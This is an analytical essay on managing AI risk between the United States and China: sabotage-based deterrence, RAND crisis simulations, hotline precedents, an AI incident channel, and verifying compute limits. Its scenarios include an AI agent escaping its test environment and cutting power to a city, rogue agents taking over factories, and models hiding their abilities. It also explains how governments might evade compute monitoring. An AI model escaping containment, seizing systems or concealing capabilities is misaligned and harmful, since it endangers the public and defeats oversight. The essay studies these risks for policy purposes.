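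The trigger for an attack is harder to define. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". China is already far behind in computing power, yet no one has disclosed a Chinese attack on an American data centre. A natural threshold would be AI that does the research on its own successors, but companies are moving towards this gradually. If models did 40% of a laboratory's research in spring and 60% by autumn, China would have to decide at what point in that increase an attack was justified.

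A defender of the proposal could reply that vague threats have worked before. The United States never specified exactly which Soviet move against West Berlin would lead to nuclear war, and the uncertainty encouraged caution. That argument is reasonable for dramatic acts, like sending tanks into a city, but less convincing for a software update from a company that releases several a year.

Escalation is the most serious problem. A state that relies on nuclear deterrence can wait until someone attacks it, whereas a saboteur has to strike first, possibly on a guess. Katzke and Futerman warn that having conventional and cyber weapons available might make an attack more likely, because leaders could convince themselves that the war would stay limited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to racing but share the worry about escalation. They add that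 the balance could become unstable if covert sabotage stopped working, because a frightened government would then have only open sabotage left.

Sabotage could also cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. If a Chinese agency secretly corrupted an American model, the model might become less obedient but no less capable. American agencies have already advised companies to alter the answers their models give to suspected Chinese distillers, a very mild form of sabotage. Once both governments expect sabotage, they have less reason to believe a message on the incident channel saying that an intruding agent escaped by accident.

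The strongest argument for the proposal is that states might behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it. If so, it would be better for Washington and Beijing to discuss which actions they would find intolerable than to find out during a crisis. But this is an argument for holding talks, which the threat alone would not bring about. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States could take the less provocative course of making its AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against military uses of AI, whoever is ahead. That would lower e in the worked example, because a country that can survive coming second has less reason to race.

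### What happens when people play it out

Formal models leave out panic, office politics and bad information, so researchers also run crisis simulations with human players. In Intelligence Rising, a game that began in 2018, teams play governments, including China's, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop transformative AI. After reviewing 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, its facilitators reported that races were destabilising and that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Teams reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

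RAND has run the largest series of simulations. At one point, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. In a typical two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 people play senior American officials advising the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss a crisis, learn how it has developed, and discuss it again.

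The scenario closest to a US-China race is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times. Players learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried most about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

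In Robot Insurgency, a simulation that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players thought a Chinese attack would be an act of war and require them to act quickly around Taiwan. But if a rogue AI agent was responsible, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop it spreading. They saw that they could hardly do both. Fear of further attacks pushed them towards the more aggressive options.

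A week later in the scenario, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have begun to take over factories. Many players doubted that the United States could respond effectively at that point. They wanted backup systems, a way to shut down selected machines, and people who could quickly analyse a hostile model, but noted that most of the expertise was in private companies.

This exercise is the best evidence from any simulation that an incident channel could matter. A believable call from Beijing in the first hours might determine whether Washington prepares for war or asks for help. The exercise also shows how much depends on Washington believing the call, since a government that had launched the attack would have a strong motive to blame a rogue agent.

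RAND's after-action reports show less about China, because nobody plays China in the exercises. The players can decide to seek an understanding with Beijing, but they never find out whether Beijing would agree. RAND designed the exercises to find gaps in American preparations, not to predict what governments will do. Analysts from RAND and other research organisations made up about two-thirds of the players in the four runs of Robot Insurgency. In the scenario, players learned within a week who was responsible, which real officials might not know for months.

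The number of runs can also give a false impression of precision. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises with 119 participants on Viral Uplift, a scenario about AI and biological threats. That is a respectable sample of opinion, but the same designers wrote the crisis that all ten groups faced. About 25 tabletop exercises informed AI 2027, a widely read story of how an AI race might go. If players in those exercises often chose to race, their choices and the race in the story are not independent evidence.

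Both governments would learn more from a joint game. The idea is plausible, since members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have already worked through exercises on AI systems that behave inconsistently. If former Chinese officials played Beijing in Robot Insurgency, the organisers could see how long they took to admit that a Chinese AI agent was loose, and whether the American players believed them.

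## What nuclear hotlines and cyber pledges show

Crisis lines and rules of behaviour between rival governments have worked for decades when both sides wanted to avoid the same accident and their officials also used the arrangements in calm periods, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. They have worked much less well between the United States and China, which has left several urgent American calls unanswered. Promises to give up a useful activity that a state can carry out in secret have the worst record.

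### The line between Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode Nikita Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its cables home through a Western Union office. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that he could only pray the messenger carrying them would not stop to chat with a girl.

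The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line on 20 June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. According to the Stanley Center (2020), the agreement was their first bilateral one on arms control. The line was a teletype, which gave leaders time to translate and think. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, it ran through a transatlantic cable with a radio circuit as backup, and each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature.

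Nobody can prove that the line ever prevented a war. In the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, though, the United States used it to keep Moscow from misreading the movements of the American fleet, according to the official history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). When Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, President Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. The line helped less when the two governments really disagreed. They used it again in the 1973 war, but American forces still went on higher alert worldwide after Moscow threatened to intervene. In 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, with no effect.

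Two later agreements come closer to what an AI channel needs. In 1971 each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war, and to try to make the weapon harmless. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange standard messages around the clock about missiles and treaties. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the centres' work expanded to cyber crises in 2013. On 31 October 2016, after Russian hackers had leaked the Democrats' emails, Barack Obama sent Vladimir Putin a warning about election interference.

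### Rules for warships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other. An American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 banned specific acts, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in a mock attack. Each navy had to give several days' notice of exercises that endangered shipping. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents, and they handled complaints through naval attachés.

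American naval officials reported far fewer dangerous encounters afterwards, and the yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The agreement worked partly because it required little of either navy, and neither had to give up a ship. It also left legal disputes unsettled. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about whether foreign warships could sail through Soviet territorial waters there.

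### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China signed an agreement on maritime military talks in January 1998 and announced a secure line between their presidents that April, as War on the Rocks recounts. They agreed on a separate defence telephone link in 2008.

On 1 April 2001, an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing, and China held the 24 Americans aboard for 11 days. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the collision, as they had when American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. A former Pentagon adviser told Fortune (2023) that the phone "just rang" during that incident, and that officials spoke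 about 24 hours later.

After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing said Washington had not created the proper atmosphere. Fortune reports that the rules for the defence link allow at least 48 hours to respond, though they do not stop senior officials from talking immediately.

In *A Crisis in Communication*, Chen (2023) describes China as consistently refusing American calls during crises. Chinese officers have long suspected that a reliable line would encourage American ships and planes to come closer. An officer who answers may also not be allowed to say anything until the Party leadership has decided on its position. But General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, did reach his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about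 to attack. China seems more willing to take calls that offer reassurance than calls that demand an explanation.

### The promise on commercial hacking

By 2015, American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans, and the US government was preparing sanctions. On 25 September, Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. They also set up ministerial talks twice a year and a hotline for complaints.

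The security company FireEye studied 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China, and reported in 2016 that these intrusions had fallen sharply. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of the hackers and American legal action, which included charges against five Chinese officers. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported an attempted intrusion on the day after the pledge.

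Chinese hacking may also have become harder to see, because much of it moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilful. In November 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. China denied breaking it. The pledge probably helped for a year or two, while Xi was already reining in the military's hackers and wanted to avoid sanctions.

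The wording made violations hard to prove because it allowed spying for national security. If a Chinese agency stole the plans for a jet engine, investigators might identify the hackers but could not easily show whether the plans were meant for the air force or an airline supplier.

### A ban that Moscow secretly broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. Richard Nixon had already given up the American programme in 1969. The treaty has no inspectors, and complaints go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

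The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, partly under a civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, argues that Beijing favours AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, while the rule of law would make Americans comply. It compares this to Soviet conduct over nuclear weapons. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better precedent for such cheating, because the work happened in laboratories that looked civilian, but it does not show what China intends.

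Sverdlovsk also shows why a government might break even a promise only to report accidents. The Soviet government could not explain the leak honestly without admitting that it had broken the treaty. If the United States and China ever ban a kind of AI system, a government that secretly kept one would have the same reason to lie if the system escaped.

### What the Pugwash scientists achieved

The Pugwash conferences, the model for today's scientific dialogues on AI safety, have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. At a meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors inside both countries to pick up underground nuclear tests. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept three of them. The negotiators still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 test ban treaty left out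 underground tests and did not need the detectors.

Two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, told a 1964 Pugwash meeting that missile defences would make each side build more missiles to get past them. Soviet scientists were sceptical, and Premier Alexei Kosygin was still arguing for them in 1967, but the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on missile defences in 1972.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists considerable credit. He argues that outsiders struggled to get ideas into the centralised Soviet system, but that an idea that reached the top could quickly become policy. More sceptical scholars point out that American officials made the same case directly, and that Moscow had a new reason to want limits once the United States began building its own defences. Soviet officials probably heard the argument earlier because of the conferences, and the American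 programme made it urgent.

### Which conditions recur

The table compares these arrangements, apart from Pugwash, with the planned AI incident channel.

| Arrangement | Recent scare | Agreed definition | Routine use | Did leaders want it to work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington line | Cuban missile crisis | Not needed, as leaders could raise anything | Hourly tests | Yes |
| Incidents at Sea | Collisions and a crash | List of banned acts | Yearly naval meetings | Yes |
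| US-China military lines | Several | Rules for encounters only from 2014 | Often suspended | Beijing often did not |
| 2015 cyber pledge | Threat of sanctions | Depended on motive | Talks until 2017 | For a year or two |
| Biological weapons ban | None | Vague on quantities | Occasional conferences | Moscow did not |
| AI incident channel | Break-ins by AI agents | None published | None announced | Unclear |

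Whether leaders want a hotline to work probably matters most, because they can order the tests and settle the definitions. There are too few cases to separate the effects of the different conditions reliably.

A scare helps only if leaders hear about it and draw the same lesson. In spring 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write an intelligence report, which wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board the ship before anyone found the error, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), a Global Times article that relays CNN's reporting. The public learned of the incident only in September. Biddle (2026) complained in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology world was too busy with imaginary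 doomsdays to notice.

Christopher LaRoche, who uses Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of good crisis communication, is mainly concerned about the missing definition. According to EconoTimes, he argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an AI incident warrants a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, so either could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

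Experts differ on how often officials should use the hotline. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking, while Chen would keep the hotline for true emergencies and build trust first. The Moscow line combined the two approaches, since operators tested it hourly but leaders seldom used it. The US-China maritime talks, which Godek and Elmgren take as their model, have lasted since 1998, but Beijing has suspended them when relations soured.

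### An agent in the power network

Suppose a company in Hangzhou asks an AI agent to look for flaws in industrial software. At one o'clock on a July morning, the agent gets out of its test environment and into the network of a power company in Phoenix. At 1.40 it switches off equipment it mistakes for a simulation, and 300,000 homes and a nearby air base lose power. No Chinese official ordered this or knows about it.

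American investigators trace the intrusion to China and have good reason to suspect an attack, because Chinese military hackers known as Volt Typhoon have already hidden in American power grids, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the 2022 American nuclear review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. A blackout in one city would fall far short of that threshold, but an agent that went on to enter a nuclear command network might reach it.

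The two governments first need to know when to call. Paul Triolo told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources would be a likely trigger, so the call would come at one o'clock. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, so it would come at 1.40. The power company might have disconnected its controls in those 40 minutes.

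Beijing also has to find out that the agent has gone. Al-Sayed notes that governments use the nuclear centres to share information about their own actions, whereas here the company would have the information. Someone in Hangzhou must notice and report this within minutes, even though the report could ruin the company.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* suggests that officials could use it to say whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. At first, "under investigation" would probably be the only honest answer, and a duty officer could give it immediately if superiors had approved the wording in advance.

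Washington may not believe him. Suppose American officials put the chance of an accident at 30% before they hear from Beijing. If a is that chance, r the likelihood of a given reply after an accident and s its likelihood after an attack, then:

new chance of an accident = ar / (ar + (1 − a)s)

With invented likelihoods, Beijing's possible replies have very different effects:

| Beijing's reply | Likelihood after an accident | Likelihood after an attack | New chance of an accident |
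|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10% | 35% | 11% |
| A denial alone | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| A denial with technical help that works | 60% | 5% | 84% |

A denial alone makes Washington more suspicious, because an honest government would usually offer help too. Beijing could share a list of the computers the agent is running on, or the passwords it has stolen. It could also have the company cut off the agent's computing power while the Americans check whether the intrusion stops.

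If Beijing tended to ignore calls whatever the circumstances, Washington could infer nothing from its silence, and the estimate would stay at 30%. Washington would also have lost its best chance of finding out what had happened. Regular test calls would reduce this problem, since officials would at least know whether somebody normally answers.

### Missiles or germs?

Most people looking for lessons for AI start with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that make this comparison. Sullivan thinks it has some merit because superpowers are responsible for managing the dangers of powerful technologies. Kissinger and Allison conceded that AI is commercial and easy to copy, and it may also act by itself.

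Commercial ownership slows the warning, but governments can address this by requiring companies to report incidents. The spread of software is harder for a hotline between two governments to handle. Yang writes that nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, are kept in known places and are controlled through chains of command, and that this isn't true of most AI risk. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. If a gang in Brazil ran a Chinese model on rented computers in Frankfurt and broke into the Phoenix network, a call to Beijing might achieve very little.

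A leader's assurance is less reliable when AI can act by itself. In 1967 Johnson could tell Moscow what his aircraft were doing because they were under his command. A Chinese leader might sincerely want to stop the agent in Phoenix but be unable to. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is a better guide than the hotline because it requires a government to try to disable the weapon as well as give a warning.

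A Foreign Affairs essay, which Minval published in Russian, adds that the comparison gives too much credit to nuclear governance, whose success is still disputed. Recent events support this. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the year's conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Perry World House still thinks the combination of AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear subjects.

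Yang would treat AI risk more like a pathogen, with an early-warning system. The World Health Organization's rules show how such a system can work. A government asks four questions about an outbreak: is it serious, is it unusual, might it spread abroad, and might it disrupt travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the organisation within 24 hours. Officials could adapt these questions to AI agents quite easily. A warning would then reach Brazil and Germany as well as the United States.

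Disease surveillance has its own failures. The World Health Organisation first learned of covid from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website, not from Beijing. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries imposed travel bans within days, which gave every government a reason to hesitate before reporting the next outbreak. The United States has since left the organisation. Reporting within a day would also be far too slow for the Phoenix power company.

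A direct line is better when one government might mistake an accident for an attack and has only minutes to decide, while a wider network is better for a flaw in a model that people have downloaded around the world.

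## Whether an AI agreement could be checked

Inspectors could probably detect most very large training runs by combining satellite images, sales records and visits to data centres. They would have much more trouble checking promises about nuclear launch software or AI research, because a government could break those promises with a few computers in an ordinary building. Devices that record what AI chips are doing would help, but engineers have mainly tested them on single chips and racks of servers.

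### What inspectors would have to see

If the United States and China promised that no machine would launch nuclear weapons by itself, inspectors would need to know that a launch is impossible without a person's consent. A demonstration could not prove this. Chinese officers could show American visitors a console where a colonel turns a key, but the visitors could not tell whether the missiles would also fly without the key. The forbidden program might run on one server, so it would need no special building or power supply. According to an Oxford study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), detailed rules for AI in weapons are likely to face severe political obstacles.

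A limit on the computation used to train a model is easier to check. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories and need a lot of electricity and cooling. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into four questions:

- Did the operators really do the work they declared?
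- Did that work obey the rules?
- Did the known data centres do anything else?
- Are there data centres that nobody declared?

A promise to stop recursive self-improvement at an agreed point is probably the hardest to check, partly because it is difficult to determine where that point is. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's account of how its staff used early versions of a model to improve the training of later ones. If an agreement allowed AI to do at most half of a laboratory's research, inspectors would have to decide how to count a researcher who approves 400 AI-written changes a day without reading them.

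The experiments can also be tiny. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide, and one server holds that many. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers still need big clusters to confirm them. Scher therefore suggests reviewing the code of large training runs for undeclared methods.

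The most direct check would be an outsider working inside each laboratory, as Amodei proposes. According to The Indian Express, Chinese rules do not give an independent evaluator such a continuing role.

### A training run to look for

Take a company with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. It uses 40% of that capacity for 90 days:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

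At roughly 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including its share of servers and cooling, the site draws 14 megawatts, about as much as 11,000 American homes use.

Whether this run would be legal depends on the treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four proposals, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The company would reach the lowest limit in three days and the highest in about eight years.

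The lowest limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and restrict research towards superintelligence. Anyone with more than 16 H100s in one place, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 40% use, 16 such chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

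The limit would forbid training another model like DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, so *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that need a closer look.

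### The available methods

The table draws mainly on Baker and colleagues, who describe six layers of verification: features built into chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They argue that each layer could eventually check compliance on its own, so several together would provide backup.

| Method | Readiness | Main cost | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|---|
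| Chip registry | About a year for exported chips | Record-keeping by makers and buyers | Who owns how much compute |
| Satellites and power records | In use | Small for a state with satellites | Where the large data centres are |
| Inspections | Could start at once, given access | Staff at every site | Layout and equipment, perhaps more |
| Network taps | Design stage | Trusted computers and a great deal of storage | Almost nothing, if the design works |
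| Power sensors | Laboratory tests | Sensors, and trusted computers to rerun work | Roughly what kind of work the chips do |
| Features inside chips | On sale, but probably hackable | Perhaps replacing existing chips | Little by design, a lot if they fail |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready | Rewards and protection | Whatever the person knows |
| Intelligence | In use | Existing agencies | Whatever spies can obtain |

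### Finding the chips

A registry would track each AI chip from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips and only three companies make the fast memory they need. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that officials could set up checks on the location, user and use of exported chips in about a year. They designed these checks for American export controls, but say the same checks could help monitor an international agreement.

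Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, which would leave perhaps a million untraced. The company in the example could build its whole cluster from 1% of those chips.

China may also object to the tracking itself. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), Chinese distrust of Western verification technology dates to a 2025 dispute over Nvidia that arose after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. A registry that recorded sales and let inspectors count the chips would avoid that problem, but it would have to include Huawei's factories as well as Nvidia's suppliers.

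Satellites could probably find the 14-megawatt site if nobody tried to disguise it. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts. Above that, a data centre usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. One image classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below, though there were only four. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, few enough for inspectors to visit, though the estimate is probably too low because it missed many Chinese sites.

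A determined government could hide AI chips in a factory that already has heavy power lines and cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected.

### Finding out what the chips do

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could begin visiting immediately if governments let them in. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that a member state may not refuse, although no state has demanded one. Inspectors could count chips and trace cables, but they would need instruments to tell what the chips were computing.

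One way to check an agreement is to have AI chips keep signed records of their own work. This would give the most complete information, but each country would have to trust chips that its rival might have designed or tampered with.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way around this. A device on every cable into the data centre turns the passing data into hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can practically recover the original. The inspectors keep the hashes and later pick some at random. The company, which has kept the data, then sends the matching parts to a secure computing centre that both sides trust. Computers there check that the declared work produces the results in that data, without showing the data to the inspectors.

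If a company misreports a share p of its records and the inspectors check k of them, the chance of catching it is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Checking 3,200 records would give a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports one in a thousand. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The system would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying it out on a disk, and the taps could not reveal a second data centre elsewhere.

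Sensors on the power supply are more developed. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current during permitted work. A monitor then checked for departures from that pattern. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

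This is an impressive result for one chip and a very small model. One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms from many chips at once.

The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work, which is used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of this data, the monitor completely missed one kind of disguised training. Two other tests from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but in one of them detection fell to 43% against a disguise the software had not seen before.

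Measuring how much computation took place is harder than recognising its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone set only a weak limit on the amount, because some operations use far less energy than others. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under controlled conditions, the uncertainty would fall to about 6% of a machine's capacity at best. For the cluster in the example, 6% over 90 days is more than 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or four times the amount MIRI would ban.

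Larger trials are under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system for rerunning work on a rack of H200s. It also reports that another company, Lucid Computing, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the failures too. Amodo builds this equipment, so it has reason to be optimistic, but published failures would help readers judge its claims.

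### People who might talk

Running thousands of chips takes electricians, network engineers and accountants as well as researchers, and any of them could report a violation. Scher would model rewards for whistleblowers on an American securities programme that gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview staff, as inspectors of chemical plants already have the right to do.

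Nobody knows how well this would work in a country that punishes disclosure severely. Moscow denied its biological weapons programme for years despite the programme's huge staff. Intelligence agencies can investigate without permission but may be unable to show their evidence. If Washington learned of a secret data centre from an engineer in Chengdu, it could not prove its accusation without endangering him.

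AI could also leave fewer people able to expose a secret project. Scher notes that once models can do the research themselves, such a project will need chips but hardly any scientists. Whistleblowers would then be least useful for checking the promise on recursive self-improvement, which inspectors have few other ways to verify.

### Better algorithms and scattered sites

MIRI's draft uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, the power needed for the run in the example would drop below 10 megawatts within four months.

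| Time from now | Chips needed for the same result in 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| 1 year | 3,300 | 4.7 MW |
| 2 years | 1,100 | 1.6 MW |
| 3 years | 370 | 0.5 MW |

A treaty would therefore have to lower its limit every year or slow research on algorithms. Lowering the limit would extend the treaty to ever smaller sites, which are harder to find, and slowing the research would require governments to police it.

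A company could also spread its chips across several sites, such as ten sites with 1,000 chips each. Each site would draw 1.4 megawatts and could use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. The sites would have to exchange results, but not necessarily often. If they sent one another copies of a one-terabyte model every hour, sending each copy would require about 2 gigabits a second, which an ordinary commercial fibre line can carry. Training this way may be less efficient, but a government that wanted secrecy could accept that.

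Spreading chips across many sites hides them from satellites much more easily than from a registry. A registry would still show ten thousand chips as missing if they were split among ten cities. An agreement that tracked new chips early would therefore stay effective longer than one that relied on finding the buildings where chips are kept.

### How much checking is enough

There is a strong case that verifying a strict treaty is years away. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that checking data centres could be possible "within a few years", but only with serious effort. Free Times reports that the US government considers the tools too immature for a treaty. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American,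 Chinese and European scholars, also calls for more research and testing.

Neither the United States nor China has enough people to check an AI agreement. According to Asia Society, neither has a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI. The main American testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has nearly $90 million, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

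The opposing view is that imperfect checks can be enough if cheating brings little benefit. If four independent methods each have a 30% chance of exposing a secret training run, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The real figure would probably be lower because the methods would not be fully independent. A government careful enough to hide a building would also choose its staff carefully. Still, few leaders would risk an agreement they valued for a model no better than the ones they already had. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Baker's earlier argument that preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control managed successfully.

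Which view is right depends on the limit. If the limit were set near the present frontier, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would give its owner little advantage at first, and partial checking should be enough. But if a small secret project could start a cycle of self-improvement that ends in superintelligence, even a 10% chance of missing it might be unacceptable.

How much doubt about compliance to accept is a political judgment. In the dispute that kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that neither number came from seismologists.

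The article suggests a less ambitious bargain in which each country declares its largest training runs in advance and accepts some monitoring, but may still carry them out. This would be a good first use for the new devices, because if they missed a run, the other side would lose a warning but not its place in the race. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want Washington to speed up work on verification before anyone knows whether a slowdown will be necessary. Chinese engineers should be involved from the start. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and the United States and China could similarly let each other's engineers try to fool the monitoring on a rack of chips.

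### Measures that need no inspectors

Some steps are worth taking even if the other side does nothing in return, such as sharing ways to test advanced models, which Bessent wanted to discuss in November. If American experts show Chinese ones how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, Americans are safer if Chinese companies use the test and hardly worse off if they don't.

Parallel safety rules also need no inspectors. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this approach modest but vital. A shared glossary and regular test calls on the incident line need no inspectors either. Godek and Elmgren would add a joint review after each incident, where both sides could compare the warning with what happened.

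Warnings also depend on companies reporting incidents to their own governments. Delo points out that no federal law requires American AI developers to do so, and Congress could change that without an agreement with Beijing.
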